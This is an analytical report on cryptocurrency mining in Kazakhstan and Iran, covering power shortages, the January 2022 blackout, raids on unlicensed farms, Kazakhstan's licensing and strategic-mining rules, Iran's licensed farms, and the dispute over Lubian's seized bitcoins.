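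Government estimates of the miners' power use varied widely. In November 2021 the energy minister put registered miners at 600 MW and unlicensed ones at 340 MW, while his deputy thought the unlicensed figure might be 1,000 to 1,200 MW. In January the members of parliament gave 700 MW for registered miners and more than 1,400 MW for unlicensed ones. As a rough check, the Cambridge map's January figures imply about 25 exahashes in Kazakhstan, which good 2021 machines could produce with some 750 MW. To reach the members' combined figure of 2,100 MW, the average machine would have had to use almost three times as much power for each guess. Many of the machines were old, and some unlicensed miners used graphics cards to mine Ethereum, which the map doesn't count. These factors could explain part of the gap, but the highest official estimates still look doubtful.

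The power stations were in poor condition before large numbers of miners arrived. Tokayev said in May 2021 that plants had been running for more than 40 years and had suffered 4,458 breakdowns in 2020. The World Bank had warned in 2017 of a coming power deficit. Alexander Klebanov, who owned power stations in the north, later argued that capped prices left him too little money for maintenance, though analysts quoted by Bisenov and Tobin also blamed repair contracts that went to companies with official connections. Aset Nauryzbayev, a former chairman of KEGOC's board, blamed the energy ministry for not building new plants and thought the country needed another 2,000 to 3,000 MW.

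In 2020, breakdowns on that scale had still left the country with electricity to export. In 2021, new demand, much of it from mining, used up the spare capacity that had covered them. The three coal plants that failed in October removed about as much power as demand had grown by that year, and a grid with its old surplus could probably have coped with either one alone. Miners were therefore a main cause of the shortage, but they could not have caused it on a grid in good repair, and the mining farms in the south deserve far more of the blame than the larger ones in the north.

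### January 2022: unrest, disconnection and blackout

Protests over fuel prices spread across the country in the first days of January 2022 and turned into a revolt against corruption and Nazarbayev's continuing influence. Power cuts had added to the anger, though they were not its main cause. Tokayev dismissed the government and declared a state of emergency, and Russian troops helped put down the protests. At least 225 people died.

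The authorities also shut down the internet from 5 to 10 January, with brief interruptions, according to Internet Society's *Kazakhstan cuts off internet access*. This cut machines off from their pools, and 12% of the world's hash rate disappeared within hours, according to an estimate by Larry Cermak of the news site The Block, quoted in Fortune (2022). Yet Cambridge puts Kazakhstan's share for January as a whole at 13.2%. Either many miners found another way to connect, or Cambridge's sample of pools overstated the country's share.

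On 21 January 2022, the grid operator KEGOC wrote to 196 power companies to cancel all planned supply to miners from 24 January to the end of the month. Gkritsi (2022) saw the memo and reported on it in *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*. Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid* reports that, according to the head of the miners' trade association, power had already stopped on 17 January.

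The blackout came on 25 January 2022, a day after the official cut-off, as Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022) noted. It left millions of people in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without electricity. A commission that included grid operators from all three countries traced it to Uzbekistan, and KEGOC's *The cause of the 25 January 2022 accident in the power grids* describes the sequence. At 11:59 the line between the Syrdarya power station and Tashkent short-circuited. Protective equipment then disconnected too much of the network, and Syrdarya lost much of its output, more than 1,500 MW by KEGOC's first account. Uzbekistan's grid made up the loss by drawing power through Kazakhstan. The flow on the Kazakh north–south line surged by 2,100 MW, seven times the permitted amount, and automatic switches disconnected the line to protect it.

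KEGOC said within days that mining farms had nothing to do with the accident, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan says power blackout was caused by accident* (2022). The members of parliament disagreed. The day after the blackout, before the commission had reported, they blamed it on months of overload on the north–south lines. Estecahandy also treats it as the culmination of months of excessive consumption. Unlicensed farms were still running and may have added to the load. But the surge exceeded the permitted amount by about 1,800 MW, more than even the members of parliament thought unlicensed miners used in the whole country. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, southern Kazakhstan was using 3,200 MW at the time, well below the forecast winter peak. Mining had weakened the grid, but the line would very probably have failed even without it.

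Accounts of the outage in southern Kazakhstan differ. KEGOC says that about 60% of consumers in the south kept their electricity and that it reconnected the rest within four hours. Estecahandy says the entire south lost power for about twelve hours. KEGOC was describing its own performance, so it may have understated the outage.

KEGOC extended the miners' cut-off to 7 February, and most of them never got power back. It later set electricity quotas for each industry and put mining last.

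### How unlicensed farms stayed connected

The cut-off affected miners who had registered, because KEGOC, the national grid operator, knew where they were and could cancel their deliveries. Members of parliament complained that KEGOC had no control over unlicensed farms, which kept drawing power from the grid. In a reply published by Parliament of Kazakhstan (2022), first deputy prime minister Roman Sklyar explained that these farms bought electricity through local supply companies, whose customers did not need KEGOC's permission to connect. A farm could therefore stay hidden from KEGOC as long as the people who ran the local network did not report it.

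Estecahandy's interviews show how owners obtained that silence. Klebanov's companies owned both the power stations and the local lines in Pavlodar region. A man who had set up small farms in the north, whom Estecahandy calls Bayterek, said some employees of those companies had to connect buildings without being told they were mining farms. The farms belonged to friends of Klebanov or to people who had struck a deal with him or his company. This is one man's recollection, but investigators later linked Klebanov himself to mining in the same region.

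Owners without such friends could pay bribes instead. Near Taraz, in the south, foreign investors set up a farm in a former textile factory that still officially made clothes. It was inside a special economic zone where manufacturers paid a reduced rate for electricity. The investors allegedly spent up to 1.5 million tenge, about $3,000, on bribes to employees of the regional grid company and the local electricity supplier. At mid-July 2021 rates, about 125 good machines would have earned that in a day, after electricity costs of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state paid for the subsidised tariff, which was worth far more to the investors than the bribes.

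Other farms used similar cover. Investigators found one in a special economic zone near Karaganda, and two greenhouse businesses that sold their surplus electricity to miners. The activist Arman Shurayev became suspicious of Qaz Carbon, a ferroalloy company in a subsidised zone near the same city, because of its electricity use, which he put at three or more times what such a plant should need. Bisenov and Tobin put it at more than ten times. When a reporter visited in October 2022, a company lawyer denied that there had ever been a crypto mine. A worker half an hour's drive away pointed out the building that had housed it and said the machines had been removed a few months before.

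M., the small operator in the south, declared her farms in 2021 so that she could pay the rate set for miners. Soon afterwards, representatives of the electricity company arrived with police officers and told her to stop. When she asked why, one of the officers laughed and said they had found her because she had declared herself, which she shouldn't have done. Undeclared farms nearby, whose owners she knew, kept running. Hers is a single account, but KEGOC treated registered miners the same way across the country in January. The authorities knew whom to disconnect because the miners had registered, and registration gave miners no better claim to electricity.

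### The raids and the names

On 8 February Tokayev said the state had nothing against registered mining, provided miners had licences and paid taxes and a proper price for power. He ordered the Financial Monitoring Agency, which investigates economic crime, to find every farm in the country by 15 March, and told the government to raise the mining tax tenfold. Inspectors looked for unexplained surges in electricity demand and offered rewards for tips. One official in Almaty admitted his department had found a 150-kilowatt farm in a greenhouse only because somebody reported it.

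Over five days in mid-February, inspection teams found 13 farms with a combined capacity of 202 MW. Qazaq Green's *Mining Gambit* (2022) gives regional figures, which add up to slightly less. It lists 128 MW in Turkestan region, 31.3 MW in Karaganda and 22 MW in Pavlodar. Most of the capacity was therefore in the south, where the grid was least able to supply it.

On 15 March the agency announced that 106 farms had closed, 55 voluntarily and 51 by force, and that it had opened 25 criminal cases. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* adds that the agency seized about 67,000 machines worth 100 billion tenge ($193 million), or $2,900 each. That many 3-kilowatt machines would draw about 200 MW. According to Estecahandy, the agency also claimed that national consumption fell by 600 megawatt-hours a day. That is an average of only 25 MW, so either the agency meant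 600 MW or many of the farms had stopped before the inspectors came.

Sklyar said the authorities had disconnected 120 MW of unlicensed farms by late January. Adding the February farms and the seized machines brings the total to little more than 500 MW, even if none of these totals overlap. Officials had blamed unlicensed miners for at least twice that. The farms that closed voluntarily may make up some of the difference, and rumours persisted that others had moved. Very small miners were almost impossible to find. In Shymkent, a man with 50 graphics cards in his family's shed was still earning about $750 a week from Ethereum after the inspectors had left.

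Four well-known men were among the owners the agency linked to the farms that closed voluntarily. Its announcement, quoted in ForkLog's *Over 100 Bitcoin-mining firms shut down in Kazakhstan*, linked Klebanov and Bolat Nazarbayev, the former president's brother, to farms in Pavlodar region. It linked Kairat Sharipbayev, a former chairman of the national gas company and the husband of one of the former president's daughters, to Aktobe region. Yerlan Nigmatulin, co-owner of Qaz Carbon and twin brother of a former speaker of parliament, was linked to Karaganda region. None of the four faced prosecution for mining. The agency published their names under a headline about illegal mining, but bne IntelliNews noted that it did not directly accuse Bolat Nazarbayev of breaking the law.

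Estecahandy reads the raids as part of Tokayev's campaign against his predecessor's circle, which the new government blamed for the January violence. Closing the farms took away some of that circle's income, and publishing the names tied it to the power cuts. This reading fits the timing of the announcement, which came two days after the arrest of Kairat Satybaldy, a nephew of the former president. It also fits the government's decision to publicize the names rather than prosecute.

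Politics explains less about the crackdown as a whole. KEGOC was rationing power to miners four months before the unrest, and it cut off registered companies that had no connection to the Nazarbayev family. Most of the 106 farms belonged to people who were not publicly named. The power shortage made the government act against mining, and the fall of Nazarbayev's circle removed the protection that some of the largest unlicensed farms had enjoyed. Connections still helped the four men, whose companies were allowed to dismantle and remove their machines while other owners faced seizures and criminal cases.

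### What became of the foreign miners and of Enegix

Many foreign companies began withdrawing before the raids. BitFuFu, a mining company backed by Bitmain, shipped about 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan in 2021 and abandoned them that December after weeks of power rationing. CoinDesk's *Bitmain-Backed BitFuFu Abandons Mining Rigs In Kazakhstan Due to Power Rationing* (2021) reports that it sent new machines to the United States to replace them. BIT Mining, based in Hong Kong, dropped plans for a 100 MW farm in favour of a larger one in Ohio, but Data Center Dynamics' *Bit Mining abandons plans to build cryptomine data center in Kazakhstan* notes that its machines in other companies' Kazakh farms were still running. The head of the trade association told Forkast that about nine companies started moving equipment out in a single week early in 2022.

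Leaving late was dangerous. Sébastien Gouspillou, co-founder of the mining company BigBlock Datacenter, heard from a friend in the government that the crackdown would go further than power cuts. He packed his machines into a small truck with a private driver and got them to Siberia by what he called "a special road". Many of his colleagues lost their machines to customs officers on the way to Russia. An employee of a Western mining company described violence and corruption when the authorities closed its farm at the end of 2021, and told Estecahandy that the company would never return.

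Local hosting companies could not move their substations abroad. Astana Hub expelled about 100 mining businesses, and some of them, including Xive, received tax bills for equipment they had imported duty-free years earlier. By October 2022, BTC KZ was dismantling a farm that had once held 10,500 machines and drawn 35 MW. Some of the machines were rusting on the upper racks, and workers were boxing up others for their owners abroad.

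Enegix kept its farm at Ekibastuz open, but in October 2022 the farm was running only from midnight to 8 a.m. and at weekends, at most 88 of the 168 hours in a week. It used electricity imported from Russia, despite the power stations nearby. Another miner estimated that he needed a bitcoin price of $40,000 to break even in Kazakhstan, about twice the price at the time. The manager of the Enegix farm was still planning to add 50 MW, because he expected bans elsewhere to send miners back. When a licensing law came into force in April 2023, Estecahandy found that the farm met all the law's requirements, which few smaller operators could afford to do.

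## Kazakhstan, 2023–2026: licences and electricity in exchange for bitcoin

The Law on Digital Assets, in force since 1 April 2023, gave miners in Kazakhstan a licence to operate. In return, they had to disclose to the state where their machines were, what they earned and how much power they used. In July 2026 the government offered a few very large mining farms coal power at regulated prices for ten years in exchange for some of their bitcoins.

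### What the 2023 law required

Only Kazakh companies and individual entrepreneurs may mine, and each needs a three-year licence. The law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023) provides one type of licence for miners who own a mining farm or have another legal right to it, and another for miners who put their own machines in somebody else's farm. It licenses the operators, while the machines go into a separate state register. A lawyer who helped write the law described the system to Estecahandy more loosely, as a double licence covering the site and the machines.

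Farms must be outside residential areas, which protects weak neighbourhood lines from overload. Miners must work through accredited pools, which have to keep their hardware in Kazakhstan and report miners' income to the tax authorities. An Enegix manager interviewed by Estecahandy said that before the law, owners commonly registered a farm's parent company in a low-tax country such as the United Arab Emirates and paid no tax in Kazakhstan. The ministry can suspend a licence for up to six months, but only a court can revoke it.

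The restrictions on electricity were tighter. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Electric Power Industry*, as amended in 2024, miners must buy at least 1 MW at a time and have four possible sources:

- auctions held by the single purchaser, a central buyer that resells power from many plants, within quotas set by the grid operator KEGOC
- power stations outside the national grid
- foreign suppliers
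- renewable plants that have no long-term contract with the single purchaser

Ordinary coal plants could not sell electricity directly to miners. Miners also had to install equipment that automatically cuts their load and meters connected to KEGOC's systems.

In practice, imported electricity had to come from Russia, the only neighbour with enough to export. ForkLog's *Russia to sell electricity to Kazakhstan for mining* describes an amendment to the two countries' grid agreement that would let the Russian company Inter RAO sell to Kazakh miners. According to the accompanying protocol, Kazakh law allowed miners to receive power during a shortage only from planned imports. Estecahandy thought dependence on Russia made the industry fragile, because Western sanctions might extend to buyers of Russian power and Russia could stop selling it.

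The government also wanted the coins to pass through the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own British-inspired legal system where crypto exchanges could operate. From January 2024, at least 50% of the coins miners sold had to go through exchanges licensed there, a share that KPMG (2023) said would rise to 75% in 2025. Estecahandy's figure of 55% matches neither stage. Because the rule applied only to sales, miners could avoid it by keeping their coins.

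Belousova (2026), reporting on a government briefing for the news site Caravan, writes that the state dropped the 75% requirement in 2025. It also let miners run other businesses and allowed farms in containers, whereas the 2023 law had required a building.

Miners pay corporate income tax and a levy of 2 tenge (about 0.45 cents) per kilowatt-hour. The levy is double its January 2022 rate, far short of the tenfold increase President Tokayev ordered that February.

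### Seventy-eight companies and 7,200 bitcoins

The digital ministry had 330 mining companies on its register in July 2022, and fewer than half were operating. By August 2026 there were 78, according to *Казахстанские майнеры добыли 7,2 тысячи биткоинов за три с половиной года*, a summary of ministry data in the regional newspaper Ак Жайык. Of these, 35 had their own farms and 43 rented space from others.

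Accredited pools mined about 7,200 bitcoins between the start of 2023 and May 2026. They mined 3,400 in 2024, 2,300 in 2025 and only 519.5 in the first five months of 2026, which leaves roughly 1,000 for 2023. The 2024 halving of the block reward explains some of the fall in 2025 but none of the fall in 2026. The pools mined about 1.4% of all new bitcoins in 2025 and 0.8% in early 2026, assuming 144 blocks a day. The Cambridge map put Kazakhstan's share at 13.2% in January 2022, although that figure included unlicensed farms.

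The state register lists more than 465,000 machines, far too many for this output. On a network of about 1,000 exahashes per second, a 0.8% share is about 8 exahashes, or 17 terahashes for each registered machine. A good 2021 model produces 100 terahashes. Most of the registered machines must have been idle or gone, unless their owners were sending coins through pools the state had not accredited.

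Tax receipts rose while output fell. Miners paid 9.9 billion tenge in 2024 and 22.4 billion in 2025, and about 35 billion, or $75 million, over the three years from 2023. ПРАЙМ's *В Казахстане добыли около 7,2 тысячи биткоинов с 2023 года* (2026), a Russian news agency's report on the same data, attributes the mismatch to value-added tax on imported machines, which made up much of the total. Owners pay that tax once, when a machine arrives, so the 2025 receipts are a poor guide to later years. Even with this tax included, the three-year total was a quarter of what officials forecast in 2021 for a single year.

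The ministry's totals cover only licensed companies and accredited pools, so it is harder to judge how much unlicensed mining survived. Pitolin (2026) says in the Kazakh edition of Forbes that licensed miners have thin margins and still compete with a shadow industry that refuses to become legal. Unlicensed miners avoid the levy and the cost of a compliant site, and these savings matter more as mining income falls.

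### The strategic mining rules

On 18 July 2026 the government approved a second, voluntary regime, called strategic digital mining. Government Resolution 638 sets out its terms and reserves 300 MW from GRES-1, a large coal-fired power station at Ekibastuz. An approved miner signs a ten-year contract with the station and pays no more than the station's ceiling tariff, which the energy ministry sets to cover production costs and a profit margin. This would be a large change for a farm like the one Enegix runs at Ekibastuz, which depended on Russian electricity in 2022.

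In return, the miner gives up 10% of its coins after electricity costs. Each month it calculates:

coins transferred = (coins mined − cost of electricity − cost of delivering it) × 10%

Both costs include value-added tax and are converted into coins at an official price. The miner cannot deduct machines, wages, rent or repairs. If income barely covers the power bill, the state gets almost nothing.

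The coins go first to Astana Hub, the state technology park. An investment arm of the National Bank then manages them for a national crypto reserve. According to Belousova, the reserve held $700 million in September 2026, of which managers had invested about $200 million, mostly through hedge funds. It had not bought any bitcoin directly.

### What a 150 MW farm would give and save

The value of the bargain depends on two electricity prices, which must be assumed here. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Nakispekova, 2026), an article for The Astana Times, reports that the 2026 ceiling tariffs of all power producers range from 1.46 to 56.63 tenge, which is too wide to show what GRES-1 would charge. The example below assumes that a strategic miner pays 15 tenge (3.3 cents) per kilowatt-hour, including delivery and tax, and that the same farm would otherwise pay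 20 tenge (4.5 cents).

It also assumes an exchange rate of 447.8 tenge to the dollar and a farm that draws 150 MW all year, all of it for machines as efficient as the Antminer S21 XP. Such a farm would supply about 11 exahashes. The two columns apply the income rates of 29 November and 6 December 2026, before and after the bitcoin price fell, to a whole year.

| Per year | At the 29 November rate | At the 6 December rate |
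|---|---|---|
| Mining income | $105 million | $77 million |
| Electricity at 15 tenge | $44 million | $44 million |
| Income after electricity | $61 million | $33 million |
| Coins transferred to the state | $6.1 million (about 102 bitcoins) | $3.3 million (about 76 bitcoins) |
| Saving compared with 20 tenge | $14.7 million | $14.7 million |
| Miner's net gain from the scheme | $8.6 million | $11.4 million |

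Each tenge of difference between the two electricity prices saves the farm $2.9 million a year. At the November rate, the scheme therefore pays off if ordinary power costs at least 2.1 tenge more than strategic power. At the December rate, a gap of 1.1 tenge is enough. The miner gains more from the scheme when bitcoin is cheap, because the discount stays the same while the transfer shrinks.

The rules do not exempt strategic miners from the ordinary levy of 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour, which would bring the state $5.9 million from this farm. The coins add a modest amount to that. The state gives up little if the power would otherwise go unsold, but if GRES-1 could sell it to someone else at 20 tenge, the $14.7 million discount would far exceed the value of the coins.

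### Who can meet the terms

An applicant must own a farm of at least 150 MW. The digital ministry told The Astana Times that the whole farm must be at one address, so a company cannot combine several smaller sites. Every machine must produce at least 150 terahashes per second, which rules out the typical 2021 model. The farm also needs two internet contracts and a repair workshop on site.

The financial conditions may exclude more companies than the technical ones. The applicant must have no tax debts and no pledges or other restrictions on its property. Borrowing against machines or a building is a natural way to pay for a farm this size, but a miner that did so would have to repay the loan before applying.

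The farm in the example would mine about 4.8 bitcoins a day, more than the 3.4 a day that all the accredited pools together averaged in the first five months of 2026. Two farms of the minimum size, running at full load, would use up the whole quota. The 2026 rules thus favour the large, well-connected companies that Estecahandy had expected to survive licensing.

Enegix is an obvious candidate to become a strategic miner. Its Ekibastuz farm opened with 180 MW at a single site near the power station. But its main business was hosting, and the model power contract forbids strategic miners from passing their electricity to third parties unless the law allows it. It is unclear whether that would prevent hosting.

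It is also unclear whether anyone has qualified. The rules took effect on 28 July according to Nakispekova, or 1 August according to Ак Жайык, and a decision on a complete application should take about ten working days. By mid-November the ministry had appointed the commission that reviews applications, which includes officials from the energy ministry and KEGOC, but this doesn't show that any miner had qualified.

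### Whether the contract would hold in a shortage

On paper, a strategic miner is much better protected than miners were in 2021. The model contract gives it a right to uninterrupted power within its quota, and the rules forbid unilateral changes to the quota except in the cases they list.

If a miner's consumption differs from its allotment by 5% or more for reasons within its control, the commission cuts the allotment. A miner that switched off machines to save money during a price slump could therefore lose part of its power supply. The ceiling tariff is also less secure than a ten-year contract suggests, because the ministry resets it every seven years.

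The contract also lets the power station limit or stop deliveries, without liability, wherever Kazakh law provides for it. Kazakh law governs any dispute, and the contract does not provide for international arbitration. ForkLog reported a rule that only planned imports may supply miners during a shortage. If that rule still applies, the station could lawfully stop deliveries when the miner most needs the guarantee. The miner also cannot check the full legal basis, because the government marked the parent resolution "for official use".

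In January 2022 KEGOC cut miners off without changing their contracts, and the new contract would make such a cutoff easier to defend in court. But the location helps the miner, because GRES-1 is in the north, where the 2021 shortage was least severe. Cutting off a miner there would do little for the south once the lines between the two regions were full.

But other electricity buyers are arriving in the north. The government is promoting a "valley" of data centres at Ekibastuz, and ПРАЙМ reports that its first 125 MW should open in June 2027. An energy ministry official, quoted by Serikov (2026) for the business site inbusiness.kz, doubted talk of a full gigawatt because companies had signed agreements for only those 125 MW. He also wanted new data centres to buy from the single purchaser, so the ministry does not want to give them the privilege that strategic miners currently have.

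In September 2026, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov said that growth in mining capacity should no longer be the priority, ПРАЙМ reported, but he also told the energy ministry to work out how gas and coal plants could supply miners. A deputy minister promised a month-long study of tax breaks in other countries, which could lead to changes in the law.

The state would also lose little by breaking its side of the bargain. At the example's rates, cutting off the 150 MW farm for a week would cost the government between $180,000 and $230,000 in coins and levy. That gives it very little reason to keep the machines running during a winter shortage that leaves households without power.

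## Iran: licensed farms, military connections and recurring shutdowns

Chinese miners were operating in Iran about two years before China banned mining. In August 2019 one of them, Liu Feng, told the Chinese news site 8btc that he had moved 3,000 machines there to use electricity at 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to a January 2021 CoinDesk report. Iran legalised mining in 2019, well before Kazakhstan passed its licensing law. The government still shut down registered miners' farms in January 2021, again that May and again the following winter, while many unlicensed farms kept running.

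### Cheap power and the need for foreign currency

Iran has some of the world's largest oil and gas reserves, and it sells electricity at home for a small fraction of the export price. Sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 made the fuel hard to sell abroad. Mining offered a way around them, because miners could use electricity generated from gas that Iran could not export and sell the coins anywhere. Lawyers suing over Iranian mining on behalf of terrorism victims call this "a form of electricity export" in a complaint quoted by Christensen (2026). Majid-Reza Hariri, head of the Iran-China chamber of commerce, used the same phrase to defend Chinese miners, according to The Diplomat (2021).

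Mining brought in large sums for a country short of foreign currency. Iran had almost 4% of world mining in 2020, according to the Cambridge map. At the reward then in force, 4% came to about 13,000 bitcoins a year, or $525 million at $40,000 each. The government's estimate in January 2021 was $660 million. Around that time, Iranian lawmakers approved a measure to direct cryptocurrency to the central bank to pay for imports, according to TRT World's *Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?* (2021).

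In return for legal status, miners had to register with the industry ministry, disclose their identities and equipment, and pay more for power. CoinDesk reports that the tariff rose from 482 to 1,930 rials per kilowatt-hour. It converts the new price to 4.6 cents, which assumes the official exchange rate of about 42,000 rials to the dollar. The Diplomat's conversion of a power bill from the same period implies a rate of about 225,000 rials, close to the open-market rate, which would make the new tariff only 0.9 cents. A foreign miner who could sell bitcoins for rials at the market rate therefore still had very cheap power, though Iranian factories paid even less.

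Foreign companies kept applying. The Turkish company iMiner reportedly received a licence in April 2020 for a 6,000-machine farm. BeeMiner, a Ukrainian company with a 2 MW site in Iran, planned to expand to 70 MW and was getting hosting requests from Chinese companies worried about their own government. BeeMiner's chief executive said the licence had taken two and a half months and required "some persistence, connections and resources". The ministry approved more than 1,000 permits, but by January 2021 only 24 registered farms were operating.

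Iranians who had started earlier and on a smaller scale could fare much worse. A miner whom CoinDesk calls Basir said police found his machines in 2018 while looking for a gun and at first mistook them for a spy server. He said he spent a week in jail on charges that included money laundering, and sold his house and car to pay his bail. CoinDesk could not verify his account.

### The Chinese-run farm at Rafsanjan

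The largest licensed farm was in a special economic zone at Rafsanjan, in the south-eastern province of Kerman, where companies got tax exemptions. The Iran and China Investment Development Group ran the farm, and its website described a huge data centre without mentioning mining. Two named Iranian industry figures and two anonymous miners told CoinDesk that the Chinese investor was a mining company called RHY. An adviser to President Hassan Rouhani opened the site in 2019 as a "data center", according to media reports cited in Iran International's *Bitcoin Mining In Iran Profitable Only For Chinese, Says Insider*.

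Most accounts say the farm used 175 MW, but a leaked power bill shows less than half of that. According to The Diplomat, the bill was for 58,615,905 kilowatt-hours in one month, an average of about 80 MW. CoinDesk read the bill as showing a little under 60 MW, apparently mistaking 58.6 million kilowatt-hours for 58.6 megawatts, although BBC Persian also reported a capacity of about 60 MW.

The number of machines is consistent with either 80 MW or 175 MW. Middle East Eye's *Iran* reports 54,000, each of which would have drawn 1.5 kilowatts at 80 MW, about what old models used, or 3.2 kilowatts at 175 MW, about what new ones used. RHY had posted a video of one of its sites under the title "175 MW Mine", so 175 MW was probably the farm's full capacity and 80 MW its average use that month.

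The bill is also relevant to a common complaint in Iran at the time, that Chinese miners paid less than Iranian ones. It came to more than 270 billion rials, or about 4,600 rials per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the new tariff that CoinDesk reports and nearly ten times the industrial tariff that the farm had paid when it opened. The government ordered the farm to close, though Omid Alavi, head of the Iranian company Vira Miners, believed it closed because of the increase. The increase cut the owners' profit, but 4,600 rials was about 2 cents at the market rate, less than half of what Xive was charging its clients in Kazakhstan a few months later.

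Tehran and other cities had blackouts in early January 2021, and the bill spread on social media with the claim that Chinese miners were using up the country's electricity. People demonstrated in Kerman province, and its governor ordered the farm to close, according to IranWire's *Iranian-Chinese Facility to Restart Bitcoin Mining After Blackouts* (2021). The farm went offline on 14 January, when the government also cut off all other mining farms for two weeks. Nobody accused the company of breaking its licence. Its chairman, Mohammad Hassan Ranjbar, warned that China was the only country still able to invest in Iran and that Iranians could "send them away" and be left on their own.

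In April Hossein Jalali, the member of parliament for Rafsanjan, told the chamber that mining at the farm would resume and that the Chinese money in it "should not be lost". Residents objected that the province's electricity supply had not grown since January. It is unclear whether the farm restarted. If it did, it would not have run for long, because the government banned mining nationwide six weeks later.

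### Whether miners caused the blackouts

Iran's communications minister estimated that all mining, licensed and unlicensed, used about 515 MW in January 2021. National demand had just reached a winter record of 40,000 MW, so mining's share was about 1.3%. The government put it at 2%. Some published figures were implausibly high. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that the Rafsanjan farms alone used 4% of Iran's electricity. That would have been 1,600 MW, about three times the minister's estimate for the whole country.

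The shortage began when households burned so much gas for heating that power stations had to switch to heavy fuel oil, which covered the cities in smog. The government then temporarily banned the dirtiest fuel, several plants shut down, and the blackouts followed. Sexton (2021), in *Bitcoin*, attributes the blackouts to underinvestment and mismanagement, and argues that the government blamed miners to avoid responsibility. Alavi made the same case and added that the grid's equipment was very old.

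Accounts differ on whether the power cuts stopped after the miners lost power. The Diplomat reported that they did, but the Iranian bitcoin advocate Ziya Sadr told CoinDesk, "They shut down miners, but we still have blackouts." Even if the cuts did stop, that would not prove mining had caused them, because the authorities had also closed industrial zones in several cities.

On a grid with no spare capacity, 515 MW of demand is enough to black out some neighbourhoods, and a farm drawing 80 MW may have strained the lines around Rafsanjan. But the other 98% of demand and the lack of gas contributed far more to the shortage. Although miners had been a main cause of Kazakhstan's shortage, in Iran that January they were mostly a scapegoat, and a convenient one because the best-known farm belonged to foreigners.

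### Why licensed farms lost power first

The 24 registered farms used 310 MW, an average of 13 MW each. Over the previous 18 months the authorities had also closed 1,620 unlicensed farms, which used 250 MW in total, or about 0.15 MW each. When officials needed to reduce demand quickly, one call to an average licensed farm could therefore save as much power as raids on more than 80 unlicensed ones, and the energy ministry knew where the licensed farms were. KEGOC, Kazakhstan's grid operator, disconnected registered miners a year later for the same practical reason.

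Inspectors had seized 45,000machines from unlicensed miners by mid-January 2021, which together would have used 95 MW. Alavi suspected that officials inflated their count of 1,620 farms by including people with one or two machines at home. Some may have been that small, but the average farm could have run about 50 good machines.

Cutting off licensed miners lost the state revenue, because they paid the most for power. Rafsanjan's bill alone was about $1.2 million a month. The closures also made registration less attractive. By May 2021 Iran had 50 licensed centres, twice as many as in January, but together they used only 209 MW, a third less than before, according to figures from the state power company Tavanir reported by Fortune (2021). The May ban shut them down, and in January 2022 Iran was under another temporary ban. Fortune (2022) called the future of mining there "extremely questionable".

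### Lubian, the Prince Group and the seized bitcoins

Lubian, a Chinese mining pool that appeared in the spring of 2020 and quickly became one of the largest, was also building a farm in Iran. In August 2020, its co-founder Liu Ping told 8btc that the company had its own channels for getting machines through customs and was on good terms with the energy ministry, the foreign ministry and "even the army in Iran".

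In December 2020 somebody took about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.5 billion, from the Lubian mining pool. The pool disappeared two months later, and the theft stayed unreported for years. In October 2025 the American government revealed that it had the coins. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* that it had charged Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, and was trying to confiscate 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion.

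Prosecutors allege that Chen ran compounds that forced trafficked workers to defraud people online, and that his group laundered the proceeds partly through mining and bribed officials in several countries. He allegedly boasted that mining was very profitable "because there is no cost", since stolen money paid for it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025) describes Lubian as a Chinese operation with mining sites across Asia, including in China and Iran. Chen denies the charges. Cambodia extradited him in January 2026 to China, where he also faces accusations.

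It is still unclear how the coins reached the United States. Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) describes several theories, including a well-meaning hacker and a weakness in how Lubian generated its passwords. A Chinese state agency has accused American government hackers of taking them, which the United States denies.

The link to Iran matters because Americans with court judgments against Iran can collect from Iranian assets. In a suit filed in December 2025, victims of several attacks allege that the company behind the Rafsanjan farm did business as Lubian. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 go further and call it a joint venture with the Revolutionary Guards, according to L33tz's *9/11 Families File Claim Over US Bitcoin Holdings*. Lubian describes itself as an informal collective of software engineers. American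 prosecutors, who want the coins for the government, say the coins have "only the most tenuous of connections to any Iranian entity".

Each party's account of Lubian suits its claim to the money, but a rough calculation supports the prosecutors' account of where the coins came from. At its height Lubian had about 6% of the world's hash rate, which earned around 54 bitcoins a day. If it had held that share from May 2020 until the theft and paid its users nothing, it would have collected about 12,500 bitcoins, a tenth of the hoard. The families trace only 11,166 coins directly to mining by the Rafsanjan company, and argue that the rest were the pool's reserve. Unless Lubian's owners had mined on a very large scale before the pool appeared, most of the coins must have come from somewhere else.

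The claim that Lubian and the Rafsanjan company were the same business is also doubtful. CoinDesk's sources named RHY, not Lubian, as the Chinese investor. The farm's coins could have passed through Lubian simply because the farm used that pool. 80 MW would also have supported at most 2.7 exahashes, less than half of Lubian's hash rate.

A New York federal court allowed the families to pursue their claim in March 2026, according to *Judge Says 9/11 Claimants Can Pursue Alleged Iranian Bitcoin* (Setty, 2026). In June the coins were still in dispute and worth about $8.4 billion, Florida Bulldog (2026) reported.

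### The evidence on the Revolutionary Guards

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, also controls many businesses. Journalists, exiles and American plaintiffs have accused it of mining bitcoin or protecting miners. The known documents give this little support. The power bill links the Rafsanjan farm to a Chinese-Iranian company that paid a high electricity tariff, and the authorities had certified the farm, but neither fact suggests a military partner.

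In 2019 a deputy energy minister said, without naming the Revolutionary Guards, that some miners were working in schools and mosques, which get free electricity. The government asked clerics to issue religious rulings against stealing power. The Iranian journalist Ehsan Norouzi pointed out that the Guards control a wide network of such institutions. He told CoinDesk there was no proof that all of them were mining, but that "if there is free electricity there will be a market for it".

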